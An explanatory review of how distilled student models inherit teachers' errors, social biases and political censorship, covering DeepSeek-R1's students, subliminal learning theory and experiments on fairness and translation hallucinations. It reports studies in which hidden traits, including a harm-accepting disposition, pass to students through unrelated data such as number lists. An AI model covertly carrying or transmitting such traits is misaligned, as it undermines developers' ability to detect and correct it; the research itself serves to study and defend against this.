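# Biases, Errors and Censorship Inherited Through Model Distillation, and How a Model's Origins Are Traced

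## How distillation works and what it means to inherit a behaviour

Knowledge distillation trains one AI model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to transfer the abilities of a large model to a smaller one that is cheaper to run. The student may also inherit other behaviours, including the teacher's mistakes, social biases and refusals to discuss certain subjects.

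In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, and six smaller student models distilled from it. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked all six students politically sensitive questions. When asked about Tiananmen Square, one student introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1 and then wrote, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." None of the six gave such answers to more than 0.3% of prompts. R1 also avoids the subject, but this resemblance alone does not show whether the student got its refusal from R1.

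Distillation is not improper in itself. Even Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese companies of distilling the Claude models without permission, calls the technique "widely used and legitimate" and notes that leading laboratories routinely distill their own models into cheaper versions for customers.

### Three forms of distillation

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine the scores, so that the tokens in a set of example texts become more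 probable. A student usually starts as an existing model, called its base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek made each of the six R1 students by fine-tuning a Qwen model from Alibaba or a Llama model from Meta for two or three passes over about 800,000 samples.

The forms of distillation differ in who writes the training text and in how much of the teacher's calculation is available. In the formulas below, c is the text so far, y is the next token, q is the teacher's probability and p is the student's. Each formula gives the loss, the quantity that training minimises, at one position.

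In sequence distillation the teacher writes the responses and the student fine-tunes on them as on any other text:

loss = −log p(y | c)

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, introduced the method for machine translation. They trained a large teacher, had it translate the whole training set, and trained a small student on those translations instead of the human ones. Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality. The training formula leaves out the teacher's probabilities, so much of the information in them is lost. For German to English, the teacher assigned an average probability of only 1.3% to the translation its search returned.

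Logit distillation keeps the probabilities. The student learns to match the teacher's figure for every token v in the vocabulary:

loss = −Σ q(v | c) log p(v | c), summed over all v

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) argued that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers hold much of what it has learned. An image classifier gives a BMW a very small chance of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being a carrot. In one experiment, they used a large network's outputs to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits, on a set of images from which they had removed every 3. The small network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, once they had corrected a single parameter that made the answer "3" too improbable. It must have learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for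 images of other digits.

An invented example shows the same thing for text. Suppose two teachers complete the sentence "The nurse picked up ___ bag" with one of three possible tokens. The lower rows of the table give the push that one training step applies to each of the student's scores. Hinton and colleagues showed that in logit distillation this push is proportional to the teacher's probability minus the student's. When the student trains on a sampled token, training uses 1 for that token and 0 for the others instead of the teacher's probabilities.

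| | her | his | their |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Teacher B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Student before training | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Push after either teacher writes "her" | +0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Push from teacher A's probabilities | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.15 |
| Push from teacher B's probabilities | +0.10 | −0.20 | +0.10 |

A single "her" is the same training example whichever teacher wrote it, but the teachers' probabilities at that position show the difference between them. Text also shows the difference, but it takes many examples. In a thousand such sentences, teacher A would write "his" about 300 times and teacher B about 50 times. If the developer always takes the teacher's most probable token, both teachers write "her" every time and the difference disappears at this position, though it may appear at others.

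On-policy distillation reverses the roles. The student writes the response and the teacher only scores it:

loss = Σ p(v | c) log [p(v | c) / q(v | c)], summed over all v, where the student wrote c

Developers do this because a student in use has to continue from its own output, including its errors. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that once a student has made a wrong step in a mathematical solution, the teacher's own solution no longer shows how to continue. The on-policy loss also penalises different errors from the logit loss. It is large when the student gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, whereas the logit loss is large when the student gives low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. Developers often score only the token that the student drew, using log p(y | c) − log q(y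 | c), which equals the full sum on average. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the model families whose developers have adopted on-policy distillation.

The forms of distillation a developer can use depend on their access to the teacher. Services such as GPT and Gemini generally expose only text (*EvoOPD*, 2026), so an outsider cannot compute either of the losses that contain q and must use sequence distillation. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines a partial exception, in which the student writes its own responses and the trainer derives feedback on them from the teacher's text. DeepSeek also used sequence distillation for the R1 students, although it had full access to its own teacher.

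### What counts as inheritance

A student has inherited a behaviour if the behaviour depends on which teacher it had. Showing this takes a control. The experimenter trains the same base model twice, on responses to the same prompts, from two teachers that differ in one trait, and then measures how often the behaviour b occurs in each student:

inheritance = b(student of teacher A) − b(student of teacher B)

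Whatever the base model already did, and whatever fine-tuning on those prompts does regardless of teacher, is present in both terms and drops out.

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 scenarios, one toward accepting harm to people and the other toward avoiding it. The two copies and the original then served as teachers, answering science and reasoning questions unrelated to safety. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all three teachers could answer correctly, so every training set had the same questions and only correct answers. They trained three student models, from Alibaba, Mistral and IBM, separately on each set. In the test that followed, each student ran an operation and could either pursue its goal at a stated risk to people or give something up to avoid that risk. The Alibaba student avoided the harmful option in 59% of scenarios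 after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher, and in 31% after learning from the harm-accepting one.

Chance variation between training runs is an unlikely explanation for this gap, because the order was the same for all three students, with the version trained by the unmodified teacher always in the middle. This also shows that both altered teachers moved their students, in opposite directions. When Tang and Yen repeated the test on two of the students with on-policy distillation, gaps of 7 and 9 percentage points remained, even though the teacher had written none of the training text. With a second pair of teachers, built from a Mistral model, the effect was weaker, and it nearly vanished for the IBM student. So whether a student inherits a trait seems to depend on the particular pairing of teacher and student.

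The requirement of identical prompts matters because prompts can introduce a behaviour by themselves. Anthropic reports that accounts it traced to DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives to policy sensitive queries". A student model trained on those answers would learn to steer away from certain subjects because of what the prompts requested, not because of any disposition of Claude's.

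### Why resemblance is not enough

Usually only a released model's developer can run the controlled comparison. Everyone else starts from a resemblance between the model and a suspected teacher, which could have several causes other than distillation.

Both models may have learned the behaviour from the web. Guo and colleagues state that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model on which R1 was built, was pre-trained only on web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model may have acquired knowledge from those models indirectly. This is DeepSeek's own account, and the company had an interest in giving it. The mechanism is still plausible, and any model trained on recent web pages could come to write like OpenAI's models, stock refusals included, without anyone having set out to distill them.

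Teacher and student may also share an ancestor. Two of the R1 students, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, learned from the same DeepSeek data, and neither taught the other. Li and colleagues used each as the teacher of a third model and found that the two training runs were nearly indistinguishable and that the third model performed about equally well at the end of both. An investigator who had only the third model's final performance could hardly tell which of the two was its teacher.

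A student may also inherit behaviour from its own base model. Four of the six R1 students began as Qwen models, and Naseh and colleagues note that Qwen's web chatbot shows similar political censorship. A refusal from one of those four could therefore predate its training on DeepSeek's data. Asking the base model the same question would test this. The two Llama-based students offer a rougher check, since Meta has no evident reason to build in Chinese political restrictions.

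The two halves of the student's answer in the opening case probably have different explanations. About 200,000 of the 800,000 samples covered matters other than reasoning. For these, DeepSeek reused parts of the fine-tuning data of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, including a category it labels "self-cognition", which presumably means questions about what the model is. The student most likely introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1 because its training data contained similar introductions. As for the refusal, Naseh and colleagues consider it plausible that the data also contained some censored answers, but they leave the question open. Saying that the student inherited a behaviour from R1 is also a simplification, because the reasoning samples came from an intermediate checkpoint of R1, not the finished model.

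### Weight descent and output distillation

A model can also acquire behaviour by starting from another model's weights. This is weight descent, which is distinct from imitating outputs, though a model can inherit behaviour both ways. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, started from the weights of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and learned its reasoning from text generated by DeepSeek's model.

Each relation requires different evidence. Anyone who holds two sets of weights can compare them directly, and a close match points to weight descent. For the Llama-based student, that comparison would reveal the link to Meta but not the one to DeepSeek. Evidence that a model learned from DeepSeek's text has to come from other sources, such as the model's behaviour, the statistics of its writing, or records of how its developer obtained the training data.

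A model's behaviour is an unreliable guide to whether it was built from another model's weights. The company Perplexity made R1-1776 by training R1's own weights further, using 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored topics. Naseh and colleagues tested it on 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored and found none of R1's censorship patterns in its answers. The distilled students sometimes show these patterns, even though they have none of R1's weights.

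### The behaviours in question

The behaviours a student might inherit fall into three groups. Errors are false statements, wrong answers and faulty reasoning, and they are the easiest to count because there is a correct answer to compare with. Social biases are systematic differences in how a model describes or treats groups of people. Measuring them takes many responses because they are rarely visible in one, just as a single "her" in the nurse example reveals nothing about the teacher. Policy-sensitive outputs are answers that follow a developer's or a government's rules, such as a refusal, a political line or an omission.

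Naseh and colleagues distinguish global censorship from local censorship. Global censorship covers refusals that nearly all models share, such as declining to explain how to build a weapon, while local censorship is specific to one model and reflects its developer's policies. Only local censorship is much help in tracing a model's origins, and the two are easy to confuse. For example, an existing set of 1,156 prompts about the Chinese Communist Party proved a poor test of R1's political restrictions. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also declined about 83% of the prompts, because many were harmful requests in their own right.

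## Theory of why a student takes on more than it is taught

A student can pick up a trait from training data that has nothing to do with the trait. In the best-known experiment, researchers prompted a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists, also preferred owls. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) named the effect and proved a theorem that explains part of it. Ordinary errors are simpler to explain, because the teacher's wrong answers are in the training data.

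### The shared-initialisation theorem

Suppose that a teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher takes one small step of gradient descent on some task, moving each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The student then takes a small step that brings its outputs closer to the teacher's on some inputs, which can be anything. According to the theorem, the student's step either moves its weights partly in the direction the teacher's weights moved or has no component in that direction. In the first case, the student also improves at the teacher's task without having trained on it.

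The proof is short if we treat the model's output as a straight-line function of its weights near the starting point, as Zhang and Chen do in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026). Take a single input and a single output. Let d be the list of changes in the teacher's weights, and let g be the list of slopes of the output with respect to each weight at the shared start. The change in the output is each slope times the change in that weight, added up:

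teacher's output − student's output ≈ g · d

The student minimises half the square of this gap. With a learning rate η, one step changes its weights by

student's step ≈ η (g · d) g

Multiplying this step by d, weight by weight, and adding up shows how far it goes in the teacher's direction:

student's step · d ≈ η (g · d)²

The right-hand side is a square, so it cannot be negative. With more inputs and outputs it becomes a sum of squares, and with the cross-entropy loss of language models it becomes a weighted sum that also cannot be negative. Since d was a downhill step on the teacher's task, a small step partly along d also goes downhill on that task.

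An invented model with two weights, a and b, illustrates this. Its outputs are t = a, which stands for the trait, and u = a × b, which stands for everything else. Teacher and student both start at a = 1 and b = 2, so u = 2. Training the teacher to raise t changes only a, say to 1.1, but this also raises u to 2.2. The student then trains only on u, where the gap between it and the teacher is 0.2. The slope of u with respect to a is 2, so with a learning rate of η = 0.1, one step raises the student's a by 0.1 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.04. Because t = a, the student's trait output rises by the same amount, even though the student never trained on t.

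A second student starts at a = 1 and b = −2. Most of the gap between its u and the teacher's comes from the different starting point, so measuring inheritance requires a control teacher. Here, the control is the original model, with u = 2.

| Student's starting weights | Change in a, teacher with the trait | Change in a, control teacher | Inherited change in the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 2 (same as teacher) | +0.04 | 0 | +0.04 |
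| a = 1, b = −2 | −0.84 | −0.80 | −0.04 |

The second student ends up with less of the trait than its control. When the starts differ, the student's slopes differ from the teacher's, so the square becomes a product of two different numbers, (g of student · d) × (g of teacher · d), which can have either sign. The result can also be zero with a shared start. For example, if b were 0, changing a would not affect u, and the student would learn nothing about the trait.

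Most student language models train on tokens sampled from the teacher rather than on its full output probabilities. On average, this doesn't change the direction of the training step, unless the developer filters the text or always takes the teacher's most probable token.

In practice, for language models, sharing initial weights means having the same base model. The *Nature* version of the paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), states the condition slightly more loosely, as having "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models".

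### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues accompanied the theorem with a demonstration on handwritten digits. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeats it from 100 random starts. The network has 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on labelled digits using only the first ten. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and learns only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. It then classifies real digits with 55% accuracy on average, with runs ranging from 26% to 76%, while guessing would give 10%. This student sees neither digits nor the teacher's probabilities for them, whereas the student in Hinton's experiment with the missing 3s at least had those probabilities.

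In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran a version with a single hidden layer. The student reached 75% accuracy with the teacher's starting weights and 9.5% with different ones. Accuracy was still 73% when only the hidden layer could change, but stayed at chance when that layer was frozen. The hidden layer feeds both sets of outputs, just as a feeds both t and u in the two-weight model.

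A student that starts from different weights than its teacher probably fails more completely in this digit experiment than a language model student would. A pretrained language model already has working outputs, but this student never trains the weights that turn its hidden layer into digit answers. Those weights keep their random starting values, while the teacher's hidden layer developed alongside a different random set.

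The theorem covers only one step, but Kitkana and Arora trained their students for about 300. At each step, they checked whether imitating the teacher also reduced the student's error on digits. It did 78% of the time, although the direction that imitated the teacher was almost perpendicular to the one that reduced digit error, with an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction. When they removed this slight overlap from every step, digit accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the three outputs as well as before. Li, Ying and colleagues explain that such a small effect could add up over many steps because the squared term always has the same sign, while the disturbances from changing slopes and from other training examples tend to cancel.

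This does not always happen. Zhang and Chen found that students did better as the teacher moved further from the start, but beyond a certain distance they did worse, because the slopes at the start no longer described the teacher. In another test, they taught a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then had students match only its digit answers on pictures of digits. A small fully connected network showed about 41% as much of the flaw as its teacher, while convolutional networks, the usual design for images, showed practically none. Their simulated quantum networks passed on nearly all of it. So although the theorem holds for any inputs, the push may be too small to matter.

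### Steering vectors and log-linearity

The theorem does not identify which traits will transfer, or how a liking for an animal affects a list of numbers. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that a single vector does most of the work. As a language model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, the activations, to the next. Adding a fixed vector to the activations can shift the model's behaviour, and such a vector is known as a steering vector. Blank and colleagues computed one for the teacher and one for the student:

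teacher's vector = average of (activations with the trait prompt − activations with a neutral prompt)

student's vector = average of (student's activations − original model's activations), both with a neutral prompt

The teacher's and student's vectors pointed in similar directions. To test whether these vectors caused the transfer, Blank and colleagues removed the teacher's vector while leaving the trait prompt in place, and a student trained on the resulting numbers picked up almost none of the trait. When they added the vector without the prompt, the student did pick up the trait. Undoing the student's change along its vector removed more than half of the trait. A substantial part remains unexplained, and Blank and colleagues do not claim a complete account.

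Blank and colleagues propose that a vector which makes a model favour cats also changes the numbers the model writes. A student with the same base model can reproduce those changes by acquiring the vector, and it then favours cats too. In another model, the vector for cats changes the numbers differently. When the researchers added OLMo's trait vectors to OLMo, it became worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same traits. The theory also predicts which traits will transfer. Among 16 animals, students tended to acquire the preferences that the teacher's vector could induce directly, and they acquired none of the four that it could not induce.

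This account conflicts with the theorem on one point. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, but Blank and colleagues saw no transfer in language models when they used it. In their experiments, transfer required both Adam, an optimiser that rescales the update to each weight, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains small add-on matrices. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, obtained transfer in a 160-million-parameter model with plain gradient descent on all the weights, using a much higher learning rate. So neither Adam nor LoRA is strictly necessary, though both may make transfer easier.

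Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from the model's probabilities and leave its internals aside. They describe a behaviour by a system prompt s that would produce it, meaning a standing instruction such as one to love owls. Their hypothesis, log-linearity, is that every system prompt has a vector φ(s), and every prompt p with a response r has a vector ψ(p, r), such that

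log P(r | s, p) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

Vectors with about 10,000 entries capture much of the pattern. The effect of the instruction on a given response is then

log P(r | s, p) − log P(r | p) ≈ [φ(s) − φ(no instruction)] · ψ(p, r)

This score is positive if the instruction makes the response more likely. Responses that a teacher writes under the instruction have positive scores on average, even if they are only numbers. In lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) make the working assumption that fine-tuning leaves the ψ vectors roughly in place and moves the student's φ(no instruction) in the direction of their sum over the training examples. Weak effects can then add up, and the student ends up behaving as though it had the instruction. If each of 10,000 examples contributes 0.01 in the owl direction, the total is 100, whereas contributions of the same size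 but random sign would typically total about 1.

On this account, the data need not come from a teacher with the trait. Aden-Ali and colleagues selected the pairs with the highest scores for a chosen behaviour from an existing dataset of better and worse responses. A student fine-tuned on English pairs selected this way answered in Spanish. The selected pairs also worked on students from other model families, which makes sense if different models have similar ψ vectors.

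If the ψ vectors were the same in all models, however, the owl numbers should work on any student, and they mostly do not. Perhaps the vectors are similar across models for ordinary prose but not for lists of numbers, since nothing in the pretraining data would determine which numbers an owl-lover writes. This guess would make the two accounts compatible. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) takes a more extreme view and treats the teacher as essentially a random network when it generates the data. If so, a statistically similar set of numbers should not carry the trait. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with numbers drawn independently at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer survived in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. At least in some models, much of the signal is just a preference for certain numbers.

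### How a teacher's errors become the student's

Plain error transfer requires no shared weights. Let f(x) be the correct answer for input x, and suppose the teacher gives f(x) + b(x), where b is a systematic error. The student minimises

loss = Σ [student(x) − f(x) − b(x)]², summed over the training inputs

The loss is lowest when the student's answer is f(x) + b(x), the correct answer plus the teacher's error. More data brings the student closer to this sum, because the training data never shows the correct answer without the error. *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (2021) proves a strong version of this for linear models, where a student trained on at least as many examples as there are input dimensions reproduces the teacher exactly. A student too simple to reproduce the teacher learns the nearest approximation it can represent, which may add errors of its own.

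Random errors are less of a problem, since they tend to average out. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, point out that a student can even do better with a teacher's answers than with the original data, because the teacher smooths out noise in the labels. Their concern is systematic error, and they propose to change what the teacher estimates. In their method the teacher predicts the student's mistakes, known as residuals, instead of the answers:

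1. Run the student on inputs with known correct answers and record its residuals.
2. Fit the teacher to those residuals.
3. Use the fitted teacher to estimate the student's residuals on the inputs that matter, where no correct answers are available.
4. Correct the student by these estimates, refit it, and repeat.

Suppose the correct answer is always 100 and the teacher recovers only 80% of whatever it is fitted to. A student that imitates the teacher ends at 80. Under the new method, the teacher is fitted to the student's shortfall. A student that starts at 0 has a shortfall of 100, the teacher estimates 80, and the student moves to 80. The remaining shortfall is 20, the teacher estimates 16, and the student moves to 96. The next round takes it to 99.2. The teacher is as biased as before, but the student keeps getting closer to 100 because the bias applies to a smaller shortfall each round.

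For a class of models called kernel ridge regression, Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that when the teacher has a fixed bias and the student faces different inputs from those the teacher learned on, the error from direct imitation stays above a constant at any sample size, while the residual method attains the best rate of improvement that any method can guarantee. However, an error that the teacher cannot detect in the residuals will remain. The residual method also requires some correct answers and a teacher that the developer can refit, so someone who has only the text of a closed model cannot use it. For a political question, there may be no agreed answer from which to compute a residual.

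### Copying the decision boundary

The statistical argument covers errors on inputs like those in the training data. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric reason why students also behave like their teachers on inputs they have never seen. A classifier divides its inputs into regions, one for each class, separated by decision boundaries. A label shows only which side of a boundary an input is on, while a probability also indicates roughly how far away the boundary is. In the simplest case, a straight boundary between two classes on a flat plane, the difference between the two logits is proportional to the distance from the boundary, and its values at any three points not on one line locate the boundary exactly. A student that matches the teacher's probabilities may therefore copy the whole boundary, including any misplaced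 parts.

Ojha and colleagues tested this with images altered to fool a particular teacher. The images fooled an independently trained student 44% of the time and distilled students 48% to 52% of the time. With another teacher and student, images designed to fool an unrelated network fooled distilled and independent students at similar rates, so distillation had not simply made the students easier to fool. They also tested a teacher trained to ignore colour changes. Students never saw the recoloured images in training, yet a distilled student gave the same answer to an image and its recoloured version 82% of the time, compared with 71% for an independent student.

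These teachers and students had different architectures, so they could not have shared starting weights. But the effects were modest, and they were weaker when the teacher was a transformer, the architecture behind language models, and the student was a convolutional network. In that case, the distilled student was no more likely than an independent one to be fooled by the same images as its teacher. The account also applies mainly to logit distillation. A student that has only the teacher's text is closer to someone who knows the labels but not the distances.

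### Open questions

None of these theories predicts how large the effect will be in commercial training. The theorem gives only the direction of the effect in one small training step, and the experiments that show large effects use narrow data and favourable settings. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate sizes of the add-on matrices and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on context. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt from its training, but in 13% without it, compared with 9% for the untrained model. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, reports that larger add-on matrices also work with suitable tuning, but need far more distinct examples. The choice of prompts matters too. Li, Ying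 and colleagues induced a preference for cats in 91% of answers with number lists and in 34% with medical questions, against a baseline of 3%. Ordinary training text is probably more like the medical questions than the number lists, but even 34% would be a large effect if it held up in a commercial run.

It is also unclear how much a student can inherit without sharing its teacher's starting weights, and many real students do not share them. R1 and its six students, for example, had different base models, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a refusal to pass between them through unrelated text. The theorem does not rule this out either, since it shows that shared weights are sufficient under certain conditions, not that they are necessary. Tang and colleagues found that they are not necessary. Among students whose preference exceeded that of every control, the median gain was 35 percentage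 points when teacher and student had the same base model, and 0.8 points when the models differed in both their initial weights and the order of their pretraining data. Number lists can therefore carry a preference between separately trained models, but usually a very weak one.

Text with more meaning may pass on more of a teacher's traits. In Tang and Yen's experiment, the Mistral and IBM students moved towards the attitudes of Qwen teachers after training on correct answers to science and reasoning questions. The theorem does not cover that result. Log-linearity could explain it if the three companies' models represent such answers in similar ways, but the evidence for that similarity comes mostly from data selected to have an effect.

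## Experiments on errors and social biases in ordinary distillation

Teachers also have flaws that nobody planted, such as poor accuracy on rare categories or a tendency to repeat stereotypes. In experiments, students inherit some of these flaws but not others, and develop new ones.

Most of these experiments have no control teacher, so they do not measure inheritance in the strict sense. Many compare the student with a model of the same size trained on the original data without a teacher. This shows what distillation changed, but the change need not come from a flaw in the teacher. Others compare the student only with its teacher, so the student's smaller size may explain the difference. Still others compare it only with an earlier model, so further training of any kind may have caused the difference.

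### Errors on rare classes

In *Teacher's pet* (2021), Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues distilled image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In their main experiment, the student had the same architecture as the teacher, so a difference in size could not explain the results. Compared with an identical network trained only on the labels, the distilled student was 0.4 percentage points more accurate on average but 2.6 points less accurate on the ten worst classes.

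This did not happen on every dataset. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of equal size, distillation raised accuracy on the worst class by 3.3 points. After the researchers removed images until the largest class had 100 times as many as the smallest, distillation lowered it by 1.5 points. Worst-class accuracy improved on a ten-class dataset with the same imbalance, so rarity alone does not predict the harm.

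Lukasik and colleagues traced the problem to confident mistakes. They sorted the classes of the unbalanced CIFAR-100 into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. In five groups, the teacher on average gave some wrong class a higher probability than the right one, and there the student was generally even less accurate than the teacher. They found a similar pattern with groups of people. On the Adult dataset, a standard fairness benchmark drawn from census records, distillation raised average accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered it by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women.

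### Temperature and fairness between groups

In logit distillation, developers often soften the teacher's probabilities by dividing every logit z by a temperature T before applying the softmax:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T), summed over all classes j

For example, logits of 5, 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 95%, 5% and 1% at T = 1. At T = 5 they give 52%, 29% and 19%, so the student learns more about how the teacher ranks the wrong answers. At T = 40 the three probabilities are nearly equal, so the student can learn little from them.

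Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, tested how temperature affects individual classes. For each setting, they trained five teachers and five students from different random starts and divided each class's accuracy by the model's overall accuracy. They then used a statistical test to find which classes had changed by more than chance variation between runs would explain. The table shows how many of the 1,000 ImageNet classes differed significantly for one pair of networks.

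| Temperature | Distilled student differs from a student without a teacher | Distilled student differs from its teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77 | 314 |
| 5 | 190 | 218 |
| 10 | 408 | 86 |

The test used a 5% threshold, which would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes even if distillation had no effect. The 77 classes flagged at the lowest temperature are therefore weak evidence, but 408 is far more than chance would produce. As the temperature rises, the student's strengths and weaknesses look less like those it would have learned from the labels and more like the teacher's. Overall accuracy does not show this change. It rose by about two points, while accuracy increased on some classes and decreased on others.

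A change in class accuracy is not necessarily unfair to anyone, so Mohammadshahi and Ioannou also used two standard measures of fairness between groups of people:

demographic parity difference = highest rate of positive predictions in any group − lowest rate in any group

equalised odds difference = the larger of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates

Suppose a filter flags 40% of posts about women as toxic and 36% of posts about men. The demographic parity difference is the gap between these rates, 4 points. If the filter catches 80% of the toxic posts about women and 77% of those about men, the gap in true positive rates is 3 points. If it wrongly flags 10% of the harmless posts about women and 5% of those about men, the gap in false positive rates is 5 points. The equalised odds difference is the larger of these last two gaps, 5 points. A score of zero on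 either measure means the filter is perfectly fair by that measure.

One of their experiments used a real filter of this kind. The teacher was BERT, an early language model, and the student was DistilBERT, a smaller version of it. The table shows the equalised odds difference in percentage points.

| Model | Between genders | Between races |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.63 | 1.13 |
| Student without a teacher | 4.79 | 6.41 |
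| Distilled student, T = 1 | 4.35 | 6.18 |
| Distilled student, T = 5 | 2.97 | 3.78 |
| Distilled student, T = 9 | 1.28 | 2.99 |

Higher temperatures also made a smile classifier fairer between younger and older people, though the gap fell only from 6.1 to 5.0 points. The trend did not hold at temperatures of 20 to 40, where the teacher's probabilities are almost uniform.

In these tests the teacher was fairer than the student trained without it, so the distilled student may have copied the teacher's fairness. With an unfair teacher, a higher temperature might instead bring the student closer to the teacher's unfairness. But copying cannot be the whole explanation, because the distilled filter was slightly fairer between genders than its teacher. Yamamoto and Wainwright count temperature among several heuristics that may reduce a teacher's bias but still train the student to match the teacher.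 Adjusting the temperature also doesn't help a developer who has only the teacher's text.

### Whether debiasing survives distillation

In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) tested whether correcting a teacher before distillation also benefits the student. They studied a different kind of bias, the use of shortcuts in the data. For instance, a classifier trained on photographs of water birds may learn to recognise the water instead of the birds. They applied eight debiasing methods, as well as ordinary training, to text and image models of several sizes. They then measured accuracy on ordinary test examples and on hard examples where the shortcut fails. The difference between the two accuracies is the spurious gap, which is large for models that rely on shortcuts.

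With standard distillation, the spurious gaps of teachers and students differed by 12.7 points on average, and the students were usually more biased. But when Cheng and colleagues compared distilled students with models of the same size trained with the same debiasing method but no teacher, the difference was only 2.2 points. Most of the lost robustness therefore seems to come from the student's size. It is not clear that even the 2.2 points are a harm, because the gap widened when distilled students did better on ordinary examples and about equally well on hard ones.

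A larger teacher did not reliably help, and for the smallest students it sometimes increased the spurious gap, in one case from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Better training data worked best, reducing the average difference between teacher and student from 12.7 to 8.2 points. Distilling in stages, through gradually smaller models, reduced it to 9.9. Starting the student from the teacher's weights reduced it only to 11.5, although shared weights matter a great deal in subliminal learning. All these experiments used logit distillation. They show that a developer who has tested the teacher for bias still has to test the student.

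### Hallucinations in translation

The clearest measurement of inherited errors comes from machine translation. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) trained three models for each of five language pairs: a large teacher, a small student trained on the teacher's translations, and a second small model trained on the original human translations. The student translated better than the second small model, but it also made two rare and serious kinds of error more often.

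The first was a form of memorisation in which a model produces a complete translation from its training data after seeing only part of the source sentence. Students did this 57% more often than models trained without a teacher, even though the teacher's output had contained only 18% of the original translations. The second was hallucination. Students got stuck repeating a phrase 31% more often on average, although the figure varied widely between language pairs and one pair showed no increase.

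Some of these faults were new. One source sentence in the training data ended with the name of a website, which the teacher correctly kept in its translation. When the researchers gave the student only the beginning of that sentence, it still added the website's name, while the teacher did not. Distillation also removed some errors. On badly matched sentence pairs in the training data, the student translated better than both the teacher and the model trained without a teacher.

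Dankers and Raunak then changed the teacher, which comes close to a test of inheritance in the strict sense. They briefly fine-tuned one copy of each teacher on examples that it already translated confidently and almost exactly, and another copy on random examples. Repetitive hallucinations fell by 55% in the teachers trained on the selected examples and by 59% in their students. They rose by 8% in the teachers trained on random examples and by 10% in their students. The students' rate of these hallucinations thus depended on their teacher.

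By contrast, *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that distilled language models memorised less of the training data than models fine-tuned in the ordinary way, and that a higher temperature reduced memorisation further. The form of distillation may explain the difference. The translation students learned from one fixed translation of each sentence, whereas a student that learns from softened probabilities never trains on a single correct wording.

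### Factual errors in reasoning models

Students of reasoning models can lose factual accuracy even when the teacher has gained it. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models' recall on two sets of short factual questions. DeepSeek-R1 did better on both than DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. Yet four of R1's students and a distilled Qwen3 model had lower average accuracy than the models they started from. The drop ranged from 0.4 points for the Qwen3 model to 9.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama student.

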